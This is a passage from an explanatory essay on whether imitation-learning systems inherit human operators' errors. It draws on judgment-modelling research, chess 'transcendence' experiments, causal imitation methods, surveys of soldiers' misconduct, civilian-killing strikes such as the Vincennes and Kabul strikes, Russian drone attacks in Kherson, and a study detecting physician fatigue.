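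Goldberg then compared the psychologists' judgments and their formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the psychologists averaged 0.28 and the formulas 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

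Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Because of boredom, tiredness or illness, the same person rates the same test results differently on different occasions, while a formula always gives the same answer. An equation from research on judgment separates what the formula gains from what it loses:

psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + other skill

formula's accuracy = G × E

E is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G is how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with the best one, and S is how consistently the psychologist applies it. "Other skill" is anything the psychologist gets right that a weighted sum cannot express. On average, G was 0.68, E was 0.46 and S was 0.77, so the first term, their product, was 0.24. Other skill added about 0.05. The formula raises S to 1, which increases the first term to 0.31, so it gains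 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 from other skill.

The formulas do not improve G. The best weighted sum of the scores, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, reached 0.46. Removing the psychologists' inconsistency therefore closed only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest came from the way they weighted the scores, which the formulas copied. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about how useful a piece of information is, a model of them will reproduce it.

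Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, which was better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to those averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of such research, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and formulas copied from them averaged 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the second figure from the equation above instead of testing the formulas on new cases, so it may be somewhat too high. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. The formulas' advantage was larger when people were inconsistent or inexperienced, and when they were given the relevant information. Drivers have to find that information by looking around, so copying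 them may improve on their behaviour less.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a later analysis limited to realistic tasks, also found that the formulas did better on average. The exceptions included ten clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests and beat their own formulas by 0.14 to 0.17.

Much of a formula's advantage may come from its consistency and from the researcher's choice of what to include, so these results do not prove that the formulas captured the judges' skill. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even formulas with random weights are better than real judges. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a formula for graduate admissions gave equal weight to applicants' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their college. It had a correlation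 of 0.48 with professors' later ratings of the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee. A driving network may not benefit as much, because it starts from raw camera images, in which nobody has picked out the 11 numbers that matter.

A closer precedent comes from flying. In 1992 Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and colleagues built autopilots from logs of people flying a simulated aircraft, and found that the autopilots could fly more smoothly than the people had. This became known as the "clean-up effect", and it has the same explanation as Goldberg's result. A pilot's occasional slips have no consistent connection with the instrument readings, so the learned rules leave them out. If a pilot always began the descent late, however, that habit would be consistently connected with the readings, and the autopilot would begin late too.

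### What averaging removes

Training that minimises squared error, as with the miniature car, pushes the network's output towards the average of the actions that operators took in similar situations. That average has two parts:

average recorded action = right action + average error

Suppose drivers should start braking 60 metres before a junction but start 8 metres late on average, with individual stops varying around that average by about 10 metres. Averaging 100 stops reduces the random variation to about 1 metre, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 10 centimetres, but in both cases a network that imitates the drivers brakes 8 metres late.

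Averaging also fails when the midpoint between two good actions is bad. If half the drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the branch. Engineers can avoid this by training the network to give each possible action a probability, but they then have to decide how the machine should choose among the actions.

### Choosing the most common action

A network trained on many people can sometimes do better than the best of them, an effect that gives *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) its title. In the paper's theory, a randomly chosen expert supplies the action in each situation, and a network trained on log loss with unlimited data learns to give each action the average of the experts' probabilities for it. If the network picks actions with those probabilities, its score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best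 expert. For example, a network trained on three pilots who score 90, 80 and 70 would score 80.

This changes if the network is set to choose its most probable actions more often. Engineers control this with a setting called the *temperature*, τ. The computer usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of pilots fly over an obstacle and 40% fly round it. At a temperature of 1, the network does the same. At 0.5 it flies over the obstacle 69% of the time, at 0.1 it does so 98% of the time, and close to zero it always does. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

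Choosing the action that experts take most often provably helps in two cases. The first is a single expert who usually acts correctly but sometimes picks an action at random, so the expert's most common action is always the correct one. The second is a group in which each expert is perfect in some situations and acts at random in the rest. In any situation that at least one expert has mastered, the random choices are spread over all the possible actions, so the correct action is the most common.

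Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained networks to predict the written moves. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None received the rules or a view of the board. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against a chess program.

With the temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither outperformed the best players it was trained on. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, but if different players make different blunders, a low temperature filters them out by favoring the most likely move. Lowering the temperature from 1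 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the chess program's first choice from 23% to 30% in games by the network trained on the weakest players.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the dataset capped at 1000 and least in the one capped at 1500. Random slips may account for the gap in skill between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't account for the gap between 1500 and 2000. A vote among players will not find the best move if none of them knows it.

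Professional drivers and pilots may resemble the stronger chess players. Training removes many of a beginner's scattered mistakes, and the faults that remain may be shared by people with the same training and equipment. Chess experiments can't establish this, but it is a reason not to expect most errors to cancel out when a system learns from records of skilled operators.

When errors are scattered, a vote can produce the right answer even if most of the voters are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of them and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical question,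 about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 were divided among many wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so a vote among them may fail. A model can still outperform the people it learns from if those who know most about a subject also supply most of the data on it, as when lawyers comment on legal questions more than other people do. Drivers do not select themselves by skill in this way. People who drive badly in fog still drive in it, and their recordings go into the dataset with everyone else's. A company could use fog recordings only from drivers who handle fog well, but it would first have to identify them.

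### When most operators make the same mistake

Suppose 60% of operators make the same wrong choice in a stressful situation, and the other 40% choose correctly. A copy that picks each action as often as the operators do will be wrong 60% of the time, while one that always takes their most common action will be wrong every time. If only 40% of the operators made the mistake, the second copy would never make it.

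Copying the majority's choice can fail even when operators decide independently. If each has a 60% chance of choosing wrongly, the majority of 11 recorded operators will be wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 will be wrong 98% of the time. In this case, recording more operators makes the copy more likely to be wrong. A majority vote works only if operators do not influence each other and the situation does not push most of them towards the same mistake.

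An average score can hide copied errors. Suppose 2% of situations are stressful, and operators choose wrongly in 60% of those and in 10% of the others. Their overall error rate is 11%. If the majority is right in every ordinary situation and wrong in every stressful one, a copy that takes the most common action has an error rate of only 2%. But it fails in every stressful situation, while the operators chose correctly in 40% of them.

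Copying the most common action removes rare misconduct. If one drone crew in a hundred attacks people whom the other 99 would spare, a copy that samples from the record will attack in about one such encounter in a hundred, while a copy that takes the most common action never will. This only works if the other 99 crews are in the record. If all the recordings come from a unit where such attacks are normal, the second copy will attack too. It will also speed on an empty road if most of the recorded drivers speed there.

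Taking the most common action can also remove things operators do correctly. In the drawer-opening task, for example, if operators are pausing in 90% of the recorded moments at the handle, a robot with no memory that always takes the most common action will wait forever.

### A hidden cause that lasts

Stress and tiredness create another difficulty because they affect many decisions in a row, and an operator's earlier decisions change the situation she faces later.

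*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a pilot trying to fly a drone straight in a persistent wind. A gust pushes the drone left of its line. Because the gust is still blowing, the drone's next recorded movement is also further left than the pilot intended. A network trained on the recording without information about the wind will learn that a drone left of its line should move back less than the pilot was trying to.

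A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. The pilot tries to correct half of any sideways offset at each step, and each gust affects two steps in a row:

next position = position + movement

movement = −0.5 × position + this step's gust + last step's gust

If the gusts vary independently around zero with a typical size of 1 metre, the drone typically strays 2 metres from the line. Last step's gust affects both the current position and the current movement, so behaviour cloning mixes its effect with the pilot's response. Even with unlimited recordings, the clone learns to correct 0.25 of the offset instead of 0.5. Although the pilot's rule was sound and the recordings were accurate, the clone typically strays 2.8 metres in the same wind, about 40% further than under the pilot.

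Economists deal with such problems by using an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that affects the input but has no connection with the hidden cause. Swamy and colleagues use the drone's earlier position. Where the drone was one step ago helps to determine where it is now, but it was there before last step's gust began. In the simplified example, the method takes two steps:

1. Predict each current position from the position one step earlier. The prediction cannot contain last step's gust.
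2. Fit the recorded movements to these predicted positions instead of the actual ones.

This recovers the pilot's correction of 0.5 exactly.

Swamy and colleagues offer two versions of their method for neural networks. One uses a simulator to generate fresh positions from the earlier ones. The other works without a simulator by training a second network to predict the clone's errors from the earlier position, and training the clone until those errors are no longer predictable. In tests with a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, both versions matched the expert's intended actions better than behaviour cloning did. With enough data, they performed almost as well as the expert on the walking robots. The experts were computer programs with artificial noise added to their actions, so the tests do not show how well the method would handle human stress.

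Engineers can also check for a hidden cause by comparing the corrected policy with an ordinary clone. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if both policies are ideal, the difference between them in any situation equals the hidden cause's average effect there. This difference could help engineers find the parts of a record that need a closer look.

### Tiredness lasts longer than a gust

*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives tired or distracted drivers as an example of the same problem. Zeng and colleagues found that the 2022 methods did much worse when each disturbance affected three actions in a row instead of two. In that case, the position one step earlier already contains part of the disturbance, so the method has to use an older position. They devised a statistical test for choosing how far back to go. With enough recordings,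 it chose correctly more than 80% of the time in all three simulated environments.

Older positions are less useful for predicting the current one. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) proves that the correction becomes harder as disturbances last longer. The paper's method performed worse as the disturbances lengthened from 1 step to 20.

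At five decisions a second, 20 steps take four seconds. A driver can be tired for two hours, or 36,000 decisions, and her position on the road two hours ago barely helps predict her position in the lane now. If she is tired for the whole journey, no earlier moment in the recording is unaffected by her tiredness. Shao and colleagues assume that such a moment exists, and add that engineers generally cannot verify from the data how long a disturbance lasts.

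### Why a consistent bias survives the correction

These methods also assume that the hidden disturbance averages zero. Shao and colleagues write each recorded action as

recorded action = expert's policy + noise

The method sets the average of the noise to zero, because any other average can count as a constant in the expert's policy. This is reasonable for gusts that blow equally from both sides. But if the pilot in the earlier example also had a habit of moving 0.2 metres too far left at every step, the method would recover the correction of 0.5 and also keep the 0.2-metre error. The drone would settle 0.4 metres left of its line.

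Tiredness pushes errors in one direction because it slows drivers' reactions. Suppose it delays braking by between zero and one second, with an average of half a second. At best, the method removes the variation around that average. The average delay itself becomes part of the expert's policy, so the car brakes half a second late every time. At 72 km/h, that adds 10 metres to its stopping distance.

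More recordings of the same tired drivers would not correct their errors in when to brake. Engineers would need a separate standard for when to brake, or recordings of the same people when rested.

The methods also assume that the noise adds to whatever the operator would otherwise have done. Panic may instead change the action itself: a frightened driver might swerve where a calm one would brake. Shao and colleagues say that without the assumption of additive noise, researchers can only put upper and lower limits on the expert's policy.

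### When the scene causes the stress

The wind is a hidden cause because the camera does not show it, but the cause of an operator's stress is often visible. A learner can then link the panicked action to the emergency that provoked it, as in the earlier example of the bombed convoy. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of these experiments tested it on frightened people.

Suppose that when a child runs into the road, 60% of drivers swerve into the oncoming lane out of fright and 40% correctly brake in their own lane. The sight of a child then really does predict swerving, and behaviour cloning will learn that connection. An instrumental variable would not remove it, because the method is meant to recover what the operator would do in a given situation, and here most drivers would swerve.

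Tiredness can also correlate with something visible in the camera image. If the recorded drivers were more often tired at night, the network may learn to brake later whenever the image is dark. It would then brake late on every night drive, even though some of the drivers it learned from were wide awake.

Emergencies are also rare, so even scattered errors may not cancel out. If each operator has a 40% chance of making a mistake in a particular kind of emergency, the majority of 101 operators will be wrong only about 2% of the time. With only five recordings of that emergency, the majority will be wrong 32% of the time.

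The effects of stress unrelated to the scene, such as a driver's anger after an argument at home, are easier to remove because most of the other drivers recorded in the same situations were calm. Copying is therefore likely to improve routine driving more than emergency driving. How often fear makes soldiers and drone crews break the rules is a separate question that needs field evidence.

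## How soldiers and drone crews behave under stress

In the late summer of 2006, a US Army Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq about their mental health and, for the first time in its series of surveys, about how they treated civilians. Arkin cites this survey, known as MHAT IV, in his case for robots. The army's summary of the results, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), reports that about 10% of the troops said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as other soldiers to have done so.

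Many also did not say they would report a comrade. According to press reports such as *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines agreed that they would report a member of their unit for killing or injuring an innocent civilian. Some of the others may have been undecided, because the question offered a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

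*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives different figures for the soldiers in the same survey. Only 44% would report a killing or injury. 13% had damaged property needlessly and 6% had hit or kicked someone, so at least 13% had done one or the other, more than the army's "approximately 10 percent". The published accounts do not explain the differences, so the percentages are best taken as rough.

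According to Human Rights First, the survey also found that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought that troops should treat them all as insurgents. Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* that more than a third of each group would have allowed torture to gather important information. Among the soldiers, 11% said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to get a mission done, and 6% said that members ignored them. Those two answers come closest to the decisions that a drone's log would contain, but they don't show which rules the soldiers meant.

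### How often, and in which situations

Officials told Jelinek that they had chosen the units with the most combat, so the survey does not describe the whole army. The answers are also self-reports. Each soldier decided what had been "necessary", and some probably hid what they had done. The participants were ground troops, who can do things a drone pilot cannot, such as kick someone, and a kick would not appear in a vehicle's control log.

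A bigger problem for predicting what a machine would copy is that the survey counts people, while behaviour cloning trains on actions. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have 100 encounters with civilians, and 100 of the soldiers mistreat someone in two of theirs. Then 10% of the soldiers have mistreated a civilian, but in only 200 of 100,000 encounters, or 0.2%. If those 200 cases were scattered across many situations, a controller that always took the most common action for the situation would never mistreat anyone. If they all fell among 300 encounters just after an attack on the unit, soldiers would have mistreated someone in two-thirds of those encounters, and the same controller would do so every time.

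The army repeated the survey in 2007 with 2,195 soldiers and found similar rates of misconduct. Of these soldiers, 14% had damaged property needlessly and 6% had hit or kicked someone. Misconduct was again more common among soldiers with mental health problems. Among junior soldiers who spent similar amounts of time outside their base, an estimated 19% of those with a mental health problem had damaged property, compared with 10% of those without one.

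Warner and colleagues looked more closely at the causes in 421 soldiers from one infantry brigade. They scored each soldier's combat exposure from 0 to 45, based on how often the soldier had experienced events such as an ambush or a nearby bomb. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having mistreated civilians. But they had also seen more combat, and the link with PTSD disappeared once the analysis allowed for combat and other differences. Each extra point of combat exposure still multiplied the odds by 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the others, which on this estimate roughly doubles the odds.

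This is only weak evidence against a role for mental health. Only 28 of the 421 soldiers admitted mistreating civilians or their property, and only eight of those 28 had PTSD symptoms, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. For depression, the odds of mistreatment were still nearly three times as high after the adjustment, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

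If combat is the main cause, a network trained to copy soldiers could be more likely to inherit the behaviour, because sensors can record gunfire and explosions but not a soldier's PTSD. However, the exposure score covers months of deployment, and the survey has no dates to show how soon after combat the behaviour occurred. A soldier who kicked a villager might have done so ten minutes after a bombing or three weeks after it, and the network would probably find both events in the same recording only in the first case.

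### Ninety minutes of ethics training

Because there was no improvement between 2006 and 2007, the general commanding one division in Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own soldiers in small groups. In a session of 60 to 90 minutes, each group watched and discussed clips from war films. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows a unit searching a village just after a fight, and the group talked about how to handle stress and how much force was justified.

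Warner and colleagues compared a random sample of one brigade before the training with another random sample about three months after it:

| Soldiers' answers | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property when it was not necessary | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of the unit mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
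| Would report a member of the unit for injuring or killing an innocent | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance. The other changes were too large for that, but the study compared surveys from before and after the training, with no untrained group, so something other than the training may have caused them. Soldiers might also have become more careful about what they admitted, since their own commanders had just explained what was expected. Warner and colleagues consider this unlikely because both surveys were anonymous and the second came months later. The soldiers in the second sample had also seen more combat, and longer deployments elsewhere in Iraq were associated with more misconduct, which supports their case that the training worked.

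The result supports Sharkey's call for better ethical training. It also means an operator's faults can change. A machine trained on recordings of the brigade from August might have behaved noticeably differently from one trained on recordings of the same brigade from the following spring.

### Three strikes that killed civilians

The surveys asked about things soldiers knew they should not do. The best evidence on honest mistakes comes from military investigations that compared what a crew's instruments showed with what the crew believed.

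On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The ship's systems recorded the aircraft climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew expected F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas because of intelligence reports, and one sailor reported picking up a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft on the ground. Crew members then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them. It did not answer their radio warnings. About seven minutes after the aircraft took off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655.

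Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US investigation, attributed this to scenario fulfilment and thought the crew had probably distorted the data without knowing it. The sailors had trained for an attack by a fighter and were already under fire, and one false signal was enough to make the rest of the data seem to fit that scenario.

The drone crew responsible for much of the error in the Uruzgan airstrike was in no danger. On 21 February 2010, the Predator crew, at a base in Nevada, spent more than three hours watching three vehicles drive through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The crew believed the vehicles were carrying fighters to attack American special forces operating in the area. When the passengers stopped to pray, a crew member took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children. The crew disputed this, and the soldiers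 on the ground received a description of military-age men, with perhaps some adolescents. American helicopters then fired on the vehicles, which were now heading away from the soldiers, and killed at least 15 civilians, or 23 by the villagers' count.

Major General Timothy McHale's investigation found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Unlike the sailors on the Vincennes, who reported that an aircraft was descending when their instruments showed it climbing, the drone crew mostly had the facts right but explained them away.

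On 29 August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence had warned of another attack using a car of that type. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He and his colleagues loaded the car with containers, probably of water, which the people watching thought were explosives. A missile hit the car when he got home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

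Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no breach of the laws of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor evidence that fits a belief over evidence that doesn't. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch. He thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though visible to someone looking for one. He recommended, among other things, that strike teams counter confirmation bias, for example by having someone argue against the prevailing view.

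Confirmation bias can make watchers far too confident. In a hypothetical case, a tip suggests a 50% chance that a car carries a bomb. The watchers then see the driver do four things, such as load heavy containers or stop at a building they suspect, and they treat each as doubling the odds of a bomb. The odds rise from even to 16 to 1, so they become 94% sure. If aid workers do those things just as often as bombers, the four observations are not evidence of a bomb, and the chance is still 50%. Eight hours of watching would make the watchers even more overconfident, because they would have more of these observations to count.

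That helps explain why more time did not save the people in Uruzgan and Kabul. Scenario fulfilment fits all three cases better than Arkin's other reasons for preferring robots. But a machine that counted the same four observations as evidence of a bomb would reach the same conclusion as the watchers with equal confidence, even without stress.

The three cases are little help in estimating how common such errors are. Investigators examined them because civilians had died, and there is seldom an inquiry when a crew wrongly suspects somebody but decides to wait. The cases do suggest that crews can err in the same direction. Each crew had been warned about a particular threat and read unclear signs as confirming it, which is a shared bias if crews often do this.

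### Attacks on civilians in Kherson

Stress is a poor explanation for Russian drone crews' attacks on civilians along the Dnipro River in southern Ukraine. In *They are hunting us* (May 2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that the attacks were deliberate and had been going on since July 2024 in the city of Kherson and 16 other places, over a stretch of more than 100 kilometres. The crews operated from the opposite bank, mostly using modified commercial drones that drop explosives. They hit ambulances and people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus.

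Investigators interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and established where 124 of them were filmed. Most of the videos came from Russian Telegram channels, and only the drones could have recorded the footage. The crews could see their targets clearly, usually in daylight. In some attacks on cars, they waited until the car had stopped and the passengers were opening the doors. The Ukrainian prosecutor general's office counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

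The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded from this that Russian forces had committed war crimes and murder as a crime against humanity, and that the attacks followed an organised policy. It published no written order setting out the policy, but inferred it from different units' use of the same methods over ten months, the resources this took, the steady publication of the videos and the lack of any known attempt by the Russian authorities to stop the attacks. Investigators did not measure the pilots' stress, and some pilots may well have been frightened or angry. But panic does not usually last for ten months, and a panicking pilot would not wait for a car door to open.

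The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's next report on the subject, *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), extended the finding to more than 300 kilometres of waterfront in three regions. Local authorities there reported more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured since July 2024. Crews had also begun to attack houses with several drones in turn: one made a hole in the roof, a second dropped an explosive through it, and others then hovered overhead to keep people from putting out the fire. The units belonged to one group of forces under a single commander. The report, which also covered deportations, drew on 226 new interviews and more than 500 videos, and it added the forcible transfer of civilians to the list of crimes.

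The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's later *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2026) covers other matters, including the deportation of children. In a press release, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026), the United Nations in Ukraine announced the Commission's findings on power supplies and on men trafficked into the Russian army.

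Russia says that Ukrainian drones also attack civilians in the areas it occupies. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine tried twice to check this but could not reach a conclusion. Russia does not recognise the Commission, gave it no access and left 35 written requests unanswered. The residents whom investigators could interview safely had all left the area, and none had seen a drone attack on a civilian target. Because investigators could work only in Ukrainian-held territory, their evidence cannot be used to compare the two armies' crews.

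It also does not show what proportion of Russian drone flights target civilians. Kherson's governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks on the region in the 30 days to mid-August 2024, but his figure does not separate attacks on civilians from attacks on soldiers.

Faults that come from policy can affect machines that follow written rules as well as machines that imitate operators. Leaving out fear and anger would not have spared anyone whom a pilot attacked on instructions. Written rules might not help either, because in Arkin's design the obligations to attack come from rules of engagement written by the army that uses the robot. One message that appeared repeatedly with the Kherson videos was "any transport in the red zone is a legitimate target", which a programmer could easily turn into a condition for a computer. The ethical governor would then block such attacks only if somebody had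 also entered the prohibition on attacking civilians and the sensors recognised the people in the car as civilians.

### What each fault leaves in a log

A controller learns from the record that remains after a mission, with whatever label somebody has given it. The kinds of fault described so far would leave different traces:

| Fault | What the log would contain | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | An action unlike those of other operators in the same situation | Normal, or an accident if someone was hurt |
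| Misjudgement under stress | Sensor data that did not justify an attack, followed by an attack | Success, unless someone investigates |
| Unreported misconduct | An attack or other action with no sign of a breach | Normal |
| Ordered misconduct | Many similar attacks on people who are visibly civilians | Success |

Whether an engineer can detect a misjudgement in the training data depends largely on what the log keeps. The Vincennes recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, followed by a missile launch. A network trained on many such records would learn to fire at climbing aircraft with civilian codes, but an engineer who compared the radar data with the launch could spot the error. If the log had kept only what the sailors reported to the captain, it would have contained a descending fighter followed by a launch. The decision would then have looked correct, and the engineer could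 not have found the error from the log.

The log of a drone mission also omits whatever the crew chose not to film. The crew in Kabul recorded the car it decided to follow. A crew that is already sure of its target may not point the camera at the courtyard behind it, so the video won't show the children playing there. A network trained on that video cannot learn to notice them, and nobody who reviews it later can correct the label.

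The label often comes from the people who carried out the attack or from their commanders. Three days after the Kabul strike, General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, called it "righteous". A training set assembled in early September would have listed the strike as a success. The military admitted on 17 September, 19 days after the strike, that it had killed only civilians. By then, journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements and interviewed his colleagues, but few strikes get that much attention from the press.

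Unreported misconduct is even harder to find. Soldiers in a brigade studied by Warner and colleagues said they would report misconduct about 42% of the time before their training and 64% after it. Suppose that crews break the rules in 20 of 1,000 recorded missions, that each breach has one witness, and that witnesses report at the rates those soldiers gave. If engineers delete every reported mission, about 12 breaches would stay in the data as examples of normal work at the lower rate, and about seven at the higher rate.

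More witnesses would help if each decided independently whether to report. With four such witnesses to each breach, only about two of the 20 would go unreported, even at the lower reporting rate. But crew members share a commander and depend on each other, so they are likely to speak up or keep quiet together. In a unit where nobody talks, all 20 breaches would stay in the training data. Soldiers may also be less willing to report a friend than they say in surveys.

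When misconduct is ordered, it can be labelled a success, as it was in the captions on the Kherson videos. A drone dropped an explosive near a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle and injured her leg, and the caption described the individual as "eliminated with precision". Another video, of a person in civilian clothes, was captioned "Mission accomplished. Target hit." These captions were propaganda, and the army's internal records may describe the same flights differently. But if the army also records a hit as a success, a search for failed or irregular missions would miss these flights. A search for unusual behaviour would miss them too if most crews in the record behaved the same way.

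Russian commanders keep some central record of their drone flights. According to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, the commander of the forces along the river told the defence minister in July 2025 that a new control system let them "keep track of their usage". The record could be anything from a count of drones lost to a full archive of video and commands. Public descriptions of Russia's training service for drone developers do not mention whether any of its video comes from Kherson.

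There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a controller on recordings of the Kherson attacks or of the Vincennes, Uruzgan or Kabul strikes. The Telegram videos lack the pilots' control inputs, but could still help train a system that picks targets if someone labelled the people in them as targets.

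## Whether systems in medicine and driving show their operators' habits

Machines trained on records of people at work already drive cars and draft medical notes, so inherited faults should be easier to look for there than in drone warfare. They are still hard to identify, because a fault that resembles an operator's habit may have another cause. If a car rolls through a stop sign, it may have learned to do so from human drivers, an engineer may have programmed it to, or its cameras may have missed the sign.

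Three findings together would be good evidence that a system inherited a fault:

1. The fault is in the training data.
2. The system repeats it at a similar rate in similar situations.
3. The rate falls when engineers remove those examples and retrain the system.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs, and in 3,000 of them the driver rolls through. A network trained on all the recordings rolls through 29% of the time. When it is retrained on only the 7,000 full stops, it rolls through 4% of the time. To check whether the smaller dataset caused the drop, the developer trains another network on 7,000 recordings picked at random from the full set, and it rolls through 29% of the time. The drivers' habit then accounts for about 25 of the 29 percentage points, and the other 4 have some other cause.

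Retraining is the most informative of the three checks. A system can match its operators' rate by coincidence, and it can also inherit their habit but show it at a different rate, because a network that always takes the most common action would stop every time in this example, and training on outcomes can push the rate up or down. But retraining requires the original data and a lot of computing power, so in practice only the developer can do it. None of the public evidence on the systems discussed here includes a retraining check.

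### Tired doctors' notes

The medical evidence comes from *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), a study by Chao-Chun Hsu, Ziad Obermeyer and Chenhao Tan in *Nature Communications*. They trained a model on notes from 129,228 emergency department visits to recognise when the doctor who wrote a note had worked at least five of the past seven days. The model does not imitate doctors.

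*Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan, 2023), the study's preprint, describes how the detector works. The notes came from 60 doctors at one American hospital between 2010 and 2012. The detector learned to tell overworked doctors from doctors on their first shift in a week, using features such as a note's length, word choice and predictability. To measure predictability, the researchers further trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the hospital's notes and checked how easily it could guess each next word. Overworked doctors wrote more predictable notes, and used fewer words like "believe" and "think" and more like "clear" and "never".

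The detector would correctly pick out an overworked doctor's note from a pair that also included a rested doctor's note about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is too low to judge a single note, but it is enough to reveal patterns across thousands. The detector also gave higher fatigue scores to notes from overnight shifts and notes by doctors who had already seen many patients that day. Hsu and colleagues had not trained it on either factor, which suggests that it detects tiredness more generally.

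Doctors also seemed to make worse decisions when their notes scored high for fatigue. The yield of tests for heart attack, meaning the share of tests that find one, was 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score. For example, if 20 out of 100 tests found a heart attack in patients with average-scoring notes, about 16 out of 100 would find one in patients whose notes scored one standard deviation higher.

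This result is less certain than the detector's link with night shifts. The preprint puts the drop at 18%, based on 1,017 emergency visits that led to a test, and the result is only just statistically significant. The number of days a doctor had worked had no detectable effect on the yield. Hsu and colleagues reply that days worked is a crude measure, since a doctor can sleep badly before her first shift of the week. That is reasonable, but the link between tiredness and poor testing then depends on the score really measuring tiredness.

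Hsu and colleagues then gave a language model the start of each of 1,471 real notes and had it fill in the patient's history. In the published study, the model-written notes scored 74% higher for fatigue than doctors' notes. *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?*, a summary from the University of Chicago, attributes the result to "popular AI language models", but the only model the preprint names as a writer is the retrained GPT-2. The figure is therefore a poor guide to today's much stronger models.

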